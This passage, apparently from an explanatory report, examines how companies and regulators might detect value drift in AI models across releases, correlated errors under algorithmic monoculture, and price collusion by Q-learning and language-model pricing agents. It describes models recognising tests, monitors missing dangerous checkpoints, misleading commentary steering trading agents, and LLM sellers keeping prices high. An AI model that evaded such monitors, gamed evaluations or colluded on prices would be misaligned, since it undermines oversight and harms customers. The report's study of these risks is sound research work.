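A company that tested the model only with reasoning on would have noticed nothing until about 90% of the training answers were harmful, whereas the internal reading began to shift at 25%. But testing with reasoning off revealed the same drift without access to activations. When 75% of the answers were harmful, both that test and the internal reading had reached 71% of their full shift. The internal reading was therefore ahead of a poorly chosen behavioural test but roughly level with a better one.

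This hidden drift could matter because operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money. In Kaplan's tests, allowing 256 tokens of reasoning, usually too few for the model to finish, reduced the drop at 75% harmful training from 21 points to 5. A firm that later turned reasoning off could expose a change that had built up unnoticed.

Fine-tuning on correct advice alone also shifted the internal power-seeking reading, although the model became no less aligned on these questions. This shift was about twice as large as the one the harmful content then added, so about two-thirds of the total difference between the original model and the fully harmful version came from ordinary training. Kaplan therefore compares each model with one fine-tuned in the same way on benign data. Readings also differed by up to about 20% of the full shift between two training runs that differed only in their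 random starting points.

Kaplan reports the precision of his behavioural test, so a company can work out what it could miss. He first tested each model twice and checked that the difference was close to zero. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the test could reliably detect a drop of about 3 points when the model nearly always gave aligned answers, and drops of 6.5 to 11 points when its answers varied more. Halving the smallest detectable drop takes four times as many questions. If each release lost one point, comparing neighbouring releases would take about 270 questions to detect the loss, even if the models nearly always gave aligned answers. Comparing each release with the original would detect it by about the fourth release with the same 30 questions.

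To catch slow drift this way, the company has to keep the original version running. Kaplan found that readings of one unchanged model on different servers differed by up to 3 points, so saved scores are a poor substitute for testing both versions side by side. The company also needs to report traits separately. In Kaplan's preliminary run, alignment on self-interest fell by about 18 points while the overall score across seven dimensions stayed within the noise. When he repeated the test with new questions, the drop was 12 points.

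Behaviour can also seem to improve because a model gets better at recognising tests, which already affected the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If this ability grows from one release to the next, scores could stay steady while behaviour outside tests gets worse. Two AI judges rated Kaplan's questions about 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests, though the most test-like questions showed at least as much drift as the rest. Nghiem and colleagues used activations partly to avoid this problem, but they did not test their monitor on models that deliberately hide their behaviour.

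### Where a model's stances come from

If most value change happens at one stage of training, a company can watch that stage closely. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) looked for such a stage by testing Llama and Qwen models repeatedly as they turned from base models into chat assistants. The test had 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Averaging these probabilities over each topic gave support, neutral and oppose scores that add up to 1.

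For each score v, they calculated two quantities:

drift magnitude = v(end of stage) − v(start of stage)

drift time = (steps until v comes close to its highest or lowest value) / (total steps in the stage)

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Llama-3-3B, trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, gained 0.38 on the neutral score for immigration, with a drift time of 0.09, meaning that the change was almost complete after 9% of the training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions, gained 0.15 on the support score and hardly changed on the neutral one. These shifts matched the data, as about 72% of the sampled WildChat replies were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca replies were supportive. The creators of both datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not particular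 views.

In the second stage, preference optimisation, a model learns from pairs of replies, one marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues found that two widely used sets of pairs changed the models' stances little, because the better and worse replies usually differed in style rather than opinion. Some changes were sizeable, though. One method raised the support score on climate change by 0.27, about 70% of the size of the WildChat shift on immigration. When they built pairs that argued opposite sides, the outcome depended on the method. One raised support on immigration by 0.53, while another, which penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, barely changed it.

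Value drift over many releases may therefore be a series of jumps, each caused by a new set of example replies. A company can check each set before training by classifying the opinions in a sample of its replies. This doesn't require interpretability and could reveal a change in stance earlier than any comparison of finished models. It would help less with traits such as quietly giving up on silent customers, which may not appear as an opinion in any single reply.

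Outsiders usually can't see the training data, and developers update products without renaming them. Kaplan describes an audit in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### When the measuring direction goes out of date

An internal reading can change even if a model's values don't. One cause is feature drift, in which fine-tuning changes what an existing feature responds to or how strongly the model uses it. Galichin and colleagues, whose study Kaplan summarises, found that fine-tuning mostly changed how strongly a model used its existing features and created few new ones. Suppose a feature in the support model responds to customer anger, and the company adds many urgent but polite tickets to the training data. The feature might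 start to respond to urgency in general. If it is still labelled "anger", the monitor's readings would wrongly suggest that customers were angrier or that the model was more preoccupied with anger.

Another cause is basis mismatch, where two versions represent the same trait along different directions. Suppose the old version represents sycophancy along (1, 0) and the new one along (0.87, 0.5), a turn of about 30 degrees. A reply with a trait strength of 2 gives a reading of 2 in the old version. If the monitor still uses the old direction, the same strength gives 1.74 in the new version, a 13% fall in sycophancy that didn't happen. The reading could also be too high, if an unrelated property now lies partly along (1, 0).

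The mismatch is worse when a company changes its model's architecture. Some of the models that Nghiem and colleagues tested had activation vectors of 3,584 numbers and others of 4,096, so a direction from one kind can't be applied to activations from the other. The company then has to extract new directions and recalibrate. Without recalibration, Nghiem and colleagues' monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. After they refitted it on that model's data, it missed 16%. The monitor did work without recalibration on Phi-4, another 14-billion-weight model, so a company can't easily predict when an old monitor will fail.

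New directions aren't fully reliable either. Nghiem and colleagues had a language model reword the prompts that define the seven traits while keeping their meaning. The new directions were similar to the old ones on average, but Qwen's new power-seeking direction was about 49 degrees away from the old one. With the alarm threshold unchanged, the monitor missed 8.8% of dangerous checkpoints, up from 1.8%.

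A crosscoder or a learned map from one model's activations to the next one's could link the old scale to the new one at each release, but every link adds some error. If these errors are independent and each is typically 0.1 standard deviations, the total error after twenty links is typically about 0.45 (√20 × 0.1), which is larger than the alarm threshold of 0.25. A company would accumulate less error if it linked scales only when the architecture changed and kept the same directions in between.

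Behavioural tests avoid this mismatch because versions with entirely different architectures can answer the same questions. Kaplan argues that a judge's mistakes largely cancel out when the same judge scores both versions, even if both are more capable than the judge. But over twenty releases, the company would have to keep the old judge as well as the old model, and the judge would still miss any change entirely within its blind spots. The questions can also become less useful if they end up in the training data.

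### When users' values move too

All of these methods compare a model with an earlier model. People's opinions also change, and a company may reasonably want its model to keep up with them. Suppose 40% of customers at first think it acceptable for a company to close a complaint that no person has read, and the model endorses the practice in 45% of its answers. After twenty releases, the figures are 65% and 68%. The model has drifted 23 points from the original version, but the gap between it and its customers has shrunk from 5 points to 3.

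Which measure matters depends on why the customers changed their minds. If they found that automated handling of complaints works well, a model frozen at the original value would be out of touch, much as a model that held to the common attitudes of 1950 would be today. But they may have changed their minds because the model kept telling them that the practice was normal, or because no company offers anything else. The model would then have partly caused their agreement, and the shrinking gap would be no evidence that it serves them well. The activations might look the same in both cases, because the cause lies in what happened to the customers between releases.

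Models also influence later models. WildChat consists of conversations that people had with earlier chatbots, and Bhatia and colleagues suspect that models trained on it learn a neutral tone because GPT-3.5 tended to answer that way. If a company trained each version on conversations with the previous one, the new version would learn the old one's habits, along with whatever users had picked up from it. The new model and its users could then agree closely even though both had moved away from where they started.

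Satisfaction scores can hide the same process. Customers who no longer expect a real answer may give a polite non-answer four stars out of five, where they once gave it two. The score then rises, and training a model to raise it reinforces non-answers.

The company could track both references by keeping the original model and a dated record of what its customers said they wanted before they used it. It could also survey people who don't use the model, to estimate how much opinion would have moved anyway. The company would have to start the survey early, because that comparison gets weaker as the model spreads and non-users read what it writes and deal with companies that rely on it.

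## If many firms use the same model, does inspecting it reveal a systemic risk?

Suppose 1,000 companies run their support desks on the same model, and it treats a customer's silence as satisfaction. The error has the same cause at every desk, so one inspection could find that cause and one repair could remove it everywhere. If each company had built its own software, an inspector would need 1,000 inspections, and each repair would help only one company's customers.

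Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or closely related models. The name comes from farming, where a single pest can ruin a region's harvest if every field holds the same crop. Studying one model looks most useful against a slow loss of control under monoculture, because the model's internals are a common cause of thousands of decisions.

### Why shared errors don't average out

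When many people judge the same kind of case separately, their mistakes partly cancel. Suppose that each of n decisions has an error with variance s², a measure of how widely the errors spread. The errors of any two decisions have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the summed errors is n·s² for the decisions themselves, plus r·s² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives

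variance of the average error = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

With n = 1,000, this is 0.001 s² if errors are independent and about 0.30 s², roughly 300 times as large, if r = 0.3. More decisions shrink the second term but not the first.

Suppose each desk estimates what share of its closures are empty, and is typically wrong by 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the average over 1,000 desks is typically wrong by 0.16 points, so a regulator who looks at the whole industry gets an accurate figure. If the correlation between desks' errors is r = 0.3, the average is typically wrong by 2.7 points, about as inaccurate as an average over only 3.3 independent desks.

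An inspector can't determine r from the weights, because they are the same whether one company uses the model or 1,000 do. The value of r depends on how many desks use the model, how similar their instructions and customers are, and how the software at the other desks goes wrong. Inspection could explain an error, but someone would still need a list of the model's users to know how far it reaches.

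### A better algorithm can make hiring worse

Shared errors can do harm even when the shared model is more accurate than what it replaced. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks candidates with either its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

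A simplified example shows how this works. Ana is worth 10 to either firm, Ben 2 and Cal 0. A ranking is either correct (Ana, Ben, Cal) or exactly reversed. Each recruiter is right 70% of the time, independently of the other, and the algorithm is right 80% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires:

| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
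| Firm uses its recruiter | 5.13 | 4.82 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 5.82 | 5.00 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both choose it. They get 5.00 each, but would have got 5.13 each with their recruiters. When the shared algorithm is wrong, which happens 20% of the time, the first firm hires Cal, the second hires Ben, and nobody hires Ana. With separate recruiters, Ana goes unhired only if both are wrong, which happens 9% of the time. The recruiters choose Cal over Ben more often than the algorithm does, but that mistake does less harm than leaving Ana unhired.

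Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem needs two conditions, and the example satisfies both. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate must still be better on average than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better if its rival used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then for any level of recruiter accuracy, there is a higher level of algorithm accuracy at which both firms prefer the algorithm and both end up worse off.

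The losses they calculated are mostly small. In one case with three candidates, total value fell by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm got about 0.551 instead of 0.552. They also constructed cases where the total turned negative, and under one standard model of ranking errors a shared algorithm made no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

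An inspector who tested the algorithm in the example would find it more accurate than either recruiter and might approve it, even though harm comes from both firms using it. Inspection could still help. If the inspector found out why the algorithm sometimes ranks Ana last, and fixing that raised its accuracy to 85%, both firms would gain, because the shared algorithm beats the recruiters once it is right more than about 83% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan also warn that the loss may be hard to notice, since it can continue at a low level without any dramatic failure. The loss resembles the slow scenarios in that respect.

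### Do different models make different mistakes?

Firms could avoid this by choosing different models, if different models fail on different cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing several hundred language models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, so that models wouldn't look similar just because both were right.

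On one leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and more answer choices, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

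These rates are not values of r, and some of the agreement probably arises because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so two good models may both choose the most plausible one. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Comparing the models' answers revealed a resemblance that inspecting either model alone could not have revealed.

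Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with 20 language models and real résumés. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms had ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so the figure overstates the harm.

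A second simulation gave each firm one vacancy and let applicants choose between offers. Applicants who got a job did best when all the firms used the same model, because the favoured candidates had several offers. The firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model, and best when they used the latest models from different companies.

### A defence of monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think the critics exaggerate. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theorem. The most common objection to a shared algorithm is that anyone it rejects will be rejected everywhere. They reply that the number of people without a job depends on the number of jobs. If three candidates compete for two vacancies and nothing is known about how the algorithms rank people, one shared algorithm leaves a given candidate out in 2 of the 6 possible rankings. Two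 algorithms leave the candidate out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, so the chance is a third in both cases.

This works for hiring, where someone has to fill the vacancy, but not for services that a company can give or refuse to any number of customers. Suppose a customer deals with three companies, each with software that has a 20% chance of wrongly treating the customer as satisfied. All three fail the customer 0.8% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time if they share a model that makes the same mistake at each company. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that a fixed threshold for hiring would favour separate algorithms, but say this amounts to imagining more jobs. That objection doesn't apply to a support desk, which can solve more tickets.

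Their argument also supports inspection. Discrimination may be easier to find and remove when firms share one algorithm, because outcomes follow directly from its rankings. When firms use many algorithms, outcomes depend on how the rankings interact and which firm hires first. This seems right, as long as someone outside the company has access to the algorithm and a reason to look.

Another objection is that separate algorithms together use more information than a shared one. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a single algorithm could average the scores of all the separate ones. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, this combined algorithm picked the best people, separate algorithms did slightly worse, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. They are unsure that anyone would build the combined algorithm, because its designer would have to repeat the data collection behind every separate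 one.

They also expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm that finds good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks will profit. They cite a proof that, when firms can choose their own ranking method, the total value at equilibrium is at least half the best possible, and usually much closer to it. But the proof counts only value to the firms. A firm that overlooks Ana loses a good employee, so it has a reason to look again. A support desk that closes an unsolved ticket loses little, at least for a while, and its closure figures improve. Competition therefore often won't correct the errors behind a proxy gap, because they don't cost the firm money.

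Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about exploration perhaps the most compelling. An algorithm that always picks what looks best may keep underrating an option indefinitely, because it stops collecting evidence about it. If a good option does badly at first by chance, everyone who shares the same information will abandon it, whereas separate groups may keep trying it. Hedden and Raghavan don't consider this objection decisive, because a shared algorithm could explore on purpose, but they worry that users would not accept worse results now for better ones later.

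If every desk assumes that quiet customers are satisfied, nobody phones them, and no record shows that the assumption is wrong. One company that used different software and did phone them would reveal the problem. Monoculture leaves an inspector with fewer models to examine, but it may also remove the known outcomes needed to train a probe.

### What the traders had in common

Errors can also coincide because different models respond to the same surroundings. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) examined this with simulated financial trading, where the true value of an asset is known because the researchers set it.

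They first gave seven language models the same 64 trading situations, varying the gap between price and true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. For each model they worked out how strongly it traded to close the gap, then looked at the residual, the part of its trading that this did not explain. The residuals were correlated between models, and more so between models that scored higher on general tests of ability. Whether two models came from the same provider made no significant difference. The variance of a single model's residual was 0.021. Averaging over any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010, which implies an r of about 0.48 by the formula above.

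The evidence that more capable models are more correlated comes from 21 pairs of models. Each model appears in six of the pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the result is probably less certain than the reported significance suggests.

Ross and colleagues then ran a market for 100 rounds, in which the asset's true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Copies of one language model traded alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. Agreement among the copies helped in this market. The larger their share of the traders, the closer the price stayed to the true value, because they all detected the gap between the two and traded to close it.

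Next they gave every trader the same misleading commentary in every round. Eight messages claimed that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high and told the traders to use a lower one. When language models made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. With harmless commentary, every order had moved the price towards the true value. With the misleading commentary, the share of orders that did so fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

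The study's title claims more than these runs show. Sonnet had the highest ability scores of the three models and the worst result, which fits the claim, but three models are too few to show a trend. Each market also contained only one model, so the runs don't show whether mixing models would have helped.

Ross and colleagues explain why inspection might not help much. They split the leftover variance into a part shared by models of one family, a part shared by all traders because they are in the same situation, and a part unique to each trader. Suppose these parts are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. In a market of one family, the variance of the average can't fall below 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, however many traders there are. Using many families, or finding and removing the family's shared quirk through inspection, would lower this floor to 0.3. The remaining 0.3 comes from what the traders read and own, and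 no model's weights would completely account for it.

An inspector could have shown one copy of Sonnet the misleading commentary and found that it traded the wrong way. Steering might also have identified what made it rely on the commentary over the price signal. But to predict the effect on the market, the inspector would also have needed to know what share of the traders used such models and whether they all received the same news.

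### Built-in and strategic sameness

A model's surroundings also include rewards for acting like others or differently from them. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) distinguished the similarity models start with from the similarity they adopt when rewarded for it. They gave 16 language models and a group of people open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for matching another participant, and some were rewarded for differing.

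When nothing depended on whether answers matched, copies of the same model agreed more often than people did. When matching was rewarded, copies agreed 72% of the time and people 31%. When differing was rewarded, copies agreed 27% of the time and people 3.5%. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern more weakly.

Testing one model can reveal built-in sameness, since it only takes two runs of the same question. The models that agreed most without a reward also tended to agree most when they were rewarded for differing, so the test was informative. But how much the models adjusted depended on the reward, which an inspector would have to learn from the situation.

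The models' written reasoning could have misled an inspector. The models often wrote, correctly, that they should choose something obscure, and then chose the same obscure thing as one another. They did better when told to write a long list of valid answers and pick one at random. Many economic decisions resemble this task, since investors and employers often do better when they don't all make the same choice. Sellers that use different pricing algorithms may find it harder to keep prices high together.

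### When the cause is not in any model

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates clients whose AI agents read the news, choose investments, check risks and trade, and separates the model's part in a crisis from that of the software around it. Kohli cites figures showing that one provider accounted for 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. With provider shares that concentrated, the agents would behave like about 2.0 independent decision-makers, however many clients there were. Spreading clients evenly over a great many providers would raise this only to about 3.5, because the views of different providers' models are also correlated.

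But concentration did not cause the market-wide sell-offs in his simulation. The models' shared opinions mostly moved money from one asset to another. The sell-offs came from automatic rules that reduced a client's holdings when volatility rose or when losses passed 15%, and from clients opening their apps after large price moves. Using more providers changed the size of the worst sell-offs by 0.2%. Varying the rules between clients, spreading trades over several days and limiting the agents' share of trading reduced it by 63% in combination.

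This is one researcher's simulation, and the result depends partly on his assumption about how the agents form opinions. If a shared model could turn every client against all shares at once, concentration would presumably matter more. Still, the volatility rule was in ordinary program code that anyone with access could read, so an inspector who examined only the language model would not have found it. Concentration did matter when an attacker took over one provider. The damage was about 5.7 times as large in a concentrated market as in one with many providers, so inspecting a dominant model for tampering would be worthwhile.

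Different models can also have the same weak points. Developers often train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) found that models distilled from a common source had more vulnerabilities in common, so fewer distinct attacks would compromise most of them. In a small controlled experiment, the overlap grew while each model's own robustness score barely changed. A company that switched to a competitor's model to reduce its risk could therefore end up with the same weakness.

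Comparing the internals of several models might help reveal a systemic risk if the inspector looks for features they share, such as the Chinese Communist Party feature in both Qwen and the DeepSeek model built on it. Kim and colleagues suggest that similar activations in different networks may explain why the networks' errors coincide. If so, finding a fault in one model would be a good reason to look for it in others. Ross and colleagues consider a similar explanation but note that other researchers have challenged the idea that models converge on the same representations.

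### Measuring the population

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue mathematically that monitoring models in use can't prevent harm from irreversible actions, and that only measures taken beforehand, such as limiting dependence on any one model, can lower the shared risk. The argument assumes that no review can stop an irreversible action in time, and its numbers are only illustrative. It applies to a probe that raises alarms while a model is running. Inspecting a model and removing faults before release would count as prevention, but only for the faults the inspector found.

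Correlation between models is fairly easy to measure. Leaderboards already test many models on the same questions, so Kim and colleagues suggest they could also publish how often the models' errors coincide, with little extra work. Ross and colleagues want regulators to audit correlation across models as they already monitor risks that many banks share. But auditing correlation may not be enough, since in Kohli's simulated economies neither provider concentration nor the correlation of opinions predicted sell-offs well. An index based on the agents' total buying and selling explained 56% of the variation in cases held back for testing.

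To test the support desks, a regulator could send the same 500 complaints to every company and record which complaints each company left unsolved. If the companies failed on the same complaints, the regulator would next check whether they shared a model, and examine its internals only if they did. If they used different models, it would be more useful to compare their instructions, training data and targets. Existing audit rules don't require this comparison. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues found little research on what happens when several firms share the same algorithm.

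## What can inspection find when pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high?

Firms that don't share a model can still harm customers together through tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement. As with the support desk and the customers' assistants, each seller's software can look sensible on its own. Pricing is also an unusually easy case to inspect, because the software in the best-known experiment is small enough for a person to read in full.

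### A pricing program with 3,375 numbers

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated sellers that let Q-learning programs set their prices. Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning that stores what it has learned in a table, with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each cell holds an estimate of the total future profit from taking that action in that situation.

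In the main experiment two sellers chose among 15 prices, and each program remembered only the two prices from the previous period. Each seller's table therefore has 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 15 columns, or 3,375 numbers. Each number has a known meaning, unlike the weights of a language model.

After each period, the program updates the cell it has just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this period + δ × highest value in the next row)

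The learning rate α is 0.15, and δ is 0.95, so profit one period later counts for 5% less. Suppose the cell holds 6.00, the seller earns 0.32, and the highest value in the row it reaches next is 6.40. The new value is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6.40) = 6.06. The program usually picks the price with the highest value in its current row, but sometimes picks one at random so that it tries everything. These random choices become rarer over time.

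Nobody tells the programs to collude, and they can't exchange messages. To measure how far they get, Calvano and colleagues used the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Each unit costs the sellers 1. The competitive price is 1.473, at which neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing only its own price. Two sellers acting as one monopoly would charge 1.925. Under the experiment's demand formula, each seller earns about 0.223 per period at the competitive price and 0.338 at the monopoly price. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), which rebuilt the experiment to audit it, reports that the original programs reached a profit gain of 85%, meaning 85% of the way from competitive to monopoly profit, or about 0.320 each.

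Economists call high prices collusion only if rewards and punishments make it unprofitable for a firm to undercut its rivals. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues let two pricing programs settle into stable behavior, then forced one to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and then both prices climbed back.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same pattern in 1,024 new pairs, which had settled at an average price of 1.775, about 20% above the competitive level. If both sellers charge that price, each earns 0.322 per period. A seller that cuts to 1.60 earns 0.353 in that period, while its rival's profit falls to 0.227. In 1,013 of the pairs, the rival then lowered its own price, by about 0.30 on average, and prices took about five periods to recover. Each period that both sellers spend at the competitive price costs each of them 0.099 in profit, about three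 times the extra profit from the cut. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

### One table or two

An inspector with one seller's table can look up the rows in which the rival has just undercut that seller. If a low price has the highest value in those rows, the program would respond to the undercutting by lowering its own price. The inspector can learn this without running the market.

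But one table does not show whether prices end up high. For example, a much simpler program might charge whatever its rival charged last time. Two copies that start at a high price stay there, as do two that start at a low price. If the rival always charges the low price, the program follows it down after one period. The rule is identical in all three markets and would punish a price cut in each.

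Someone with both programs' tables can work out the result exactly. Once the random choices stop, each of the 225 rows leads to one price from each seller, and those two prices determine the next row, so an inspector can follow the chain from every starting point. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this, and also paired programs that had not learned together. On an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price, these new pairs scored 0.134, compared with 0.669 for pairs that had learned together. Calvano and colleagues had tried something similar while letting the programs keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

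Access to both tables also changed the interpretation of the price war. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival lowered its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it had after a cut. In 914 pairs, the two tables led back to the same prices from every possible starting point, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance.

They then calculated the most profitable strategy against each program, with that program held fixed. The single price cut in the standard test lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best strategy raised profit by 17.5% on average. In all but one pair, at least one seller could have done better by departing from its high-price routine. The programs hadn't found these strategies and had stopped experimenting.

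This is a good result for inspection, because the standard test of behaviour had suggested a working threat and the tables showed that it was mostly ineffective. This matters to a regulator, because a remedy designed to weaken a threat may do little if prices stay high only because the software has stopped looking for alternatives. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso don't dispute the original statistics, including the finding that about half the sessions ended with neither program able to gain by departing from its usual play, but they reject the claim that the price war shows punishment in the economist's sense.

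### High prices without any threat

In some markets, pricing programs may have no readiness to punish price cuts, so an inspector would not find any. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, Q-learning firms settle on strategies that never punish or reward, which it calls "naive collusion". The same high price then has the highest value in every row of a firm's Q-table, including the rows that follow a rival's price cut. The paper also gives conditions under which the programs learn to punish, with a severe rule that abandons the high price after a firm departs from it.

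Simpler programs can't punish a rival, because they keep no record of what it did. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite work by Hansen and colleagues in which such programs still reached prices above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues discuss a similar result for firms that choose how much to produce. Programs that neither kept a record of past play nor weighed future profits restricted output even more than programs that did both, so the cause was more likely a failure to learn the best strategy than collusion.

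An inspector who searched for threats would clear all of these programs, although customers pay too much in each case. Calvano and colleagues cared whether high prices came from threats or from poor learning because they expected firms to discard software that misses easy profits, so high prices caused by poor learning should not last. That argument is weaker if every seller in a market uses equally poor software and profits from it, since none would see a reason to change.

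### Evidence from petrol stations

Real firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, so the field evidence concerns prices and margins. The best-known study, by Assad and colleagues (2024), examined German petrol stations after pricing algorithms arrived. Its main result, as summarised in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), was that margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted the software.

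The result points to interaction between the algorithms, because if they had raised margins only by estimating demand better, a station should have gained from adopting one even when its rivals had not. It also suggests that an inspector examining one station's software would have needed to know what the station across the road was using to tell whether local drivers were paying more. But we can't tell from margins whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts, had stopped undercutting for some other reason, or had just become quicker at matching one another.

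Q-learning is an unlikely explanation for high prices in many real markets because it learns slowly. The algorithms that Calvano and colleagues studied needed hundreds of thousands of periods. If two shops changed their prices every hour, 500,000 periods would take 57 years. Language models start with general knowledge of business and don't need this training.

### Language models that set prices

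Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2026) replaced the Q-learning programs with language models in a market of the same kind. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes their design and repeats part of it. Each seller's agent, a copy of GPT-4 in the main experiment, set a price in each of 300 periods. It received up to 100 periods of past prices along with its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

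Both sets of instructions asked for the highest long-run profit. One added a warning against actions that undermine profitability, and the other pointed out that undercutting a competitor can increase sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both, but much higher with the first. The effect was weaker when Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first set and 29% with the second.

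Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' notes affected their prices. They rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with text that expressed concern about a price war, and let the agent choose again, and its prices rose. This resembles steering, but the researchers only changed text and needed no access to the model's activations.

Keppo and colleagues studied how easily such high prices break down. They built their agents on DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, and controlled an agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit.

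| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program with a fixed table | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
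| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The figure for three agents is surprising, since more competitors usually means lower prices. Part of the explanation may be that the competitive price is lower with three sellers. In a similar market, it is about 1.37 with three sellers and 1.47 with two, while the monopoly price is higher with three, so the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices is wider. With five sellers, the agents didn't keep prices up at all.

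The model is the same in most of these markets, yet the overcharge ranges from zero to 36%. An inspector who knew DeepSeek-R1's weights thoroughly would still need to know the instructions, the data and the number of rivals to predict the price.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, show that knowing the model and its instructions may not be enough either. They studied a market in which the cheapest seller takes every customer, so prices usually fall close to cost. Agents could keep prices high when they chose a price every period and saw all past prices, including the rival's. When agents instead set a range of prices and probabilities every 25 periods, using a summary of past results, competition drove prices down. Mixing such set-ups sometimes led to a cycle in which one agent set a high price and the other repeatedly charged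 slightly less, with both prices well above cost. They conclude that an audit should also cover how a firm connects the model to its market.

Keppo and colleagues argue that measuring outcomes is currently the only feasible way to diagnose collusion between language models, because even the best interpretability methods can't fully explain how a model turns inputs into outputs. They add that high prices hurt customers whatever caused them.

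Prices are the best evidence of harm, but a partial explanation can still be useful, as the experiment with the agents' notes shows. Measuring harm from prices requires a competitive benchmark. Researchers can calculate one in a simulation because they chose the costs and the demand, but a regulator in a real market has to estimate both. A high price also doesn't show which change would lower it, so a regulator would at least want to try several changes on copies of the sellers' agents.

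### Reading what the agents write

Language models often write out their reasoning before they choose a price, and a regulator could read it. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested how much this would help. Nine models played 300 rounds against copies of themselves or in groups of three, and had to reason step by step each time.

Lee and Park measured whether the reasoning was faithful, meaning that it matched what the agents did. For the two-seller markets, another language model listed the causal links claimed in each agent's reasoning, such as "my rival's price affects mine". Statistical tests then produced a second list, of which quantities predicted which others in the record of prices, sales and profits. One part of the score is the number of links that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one.

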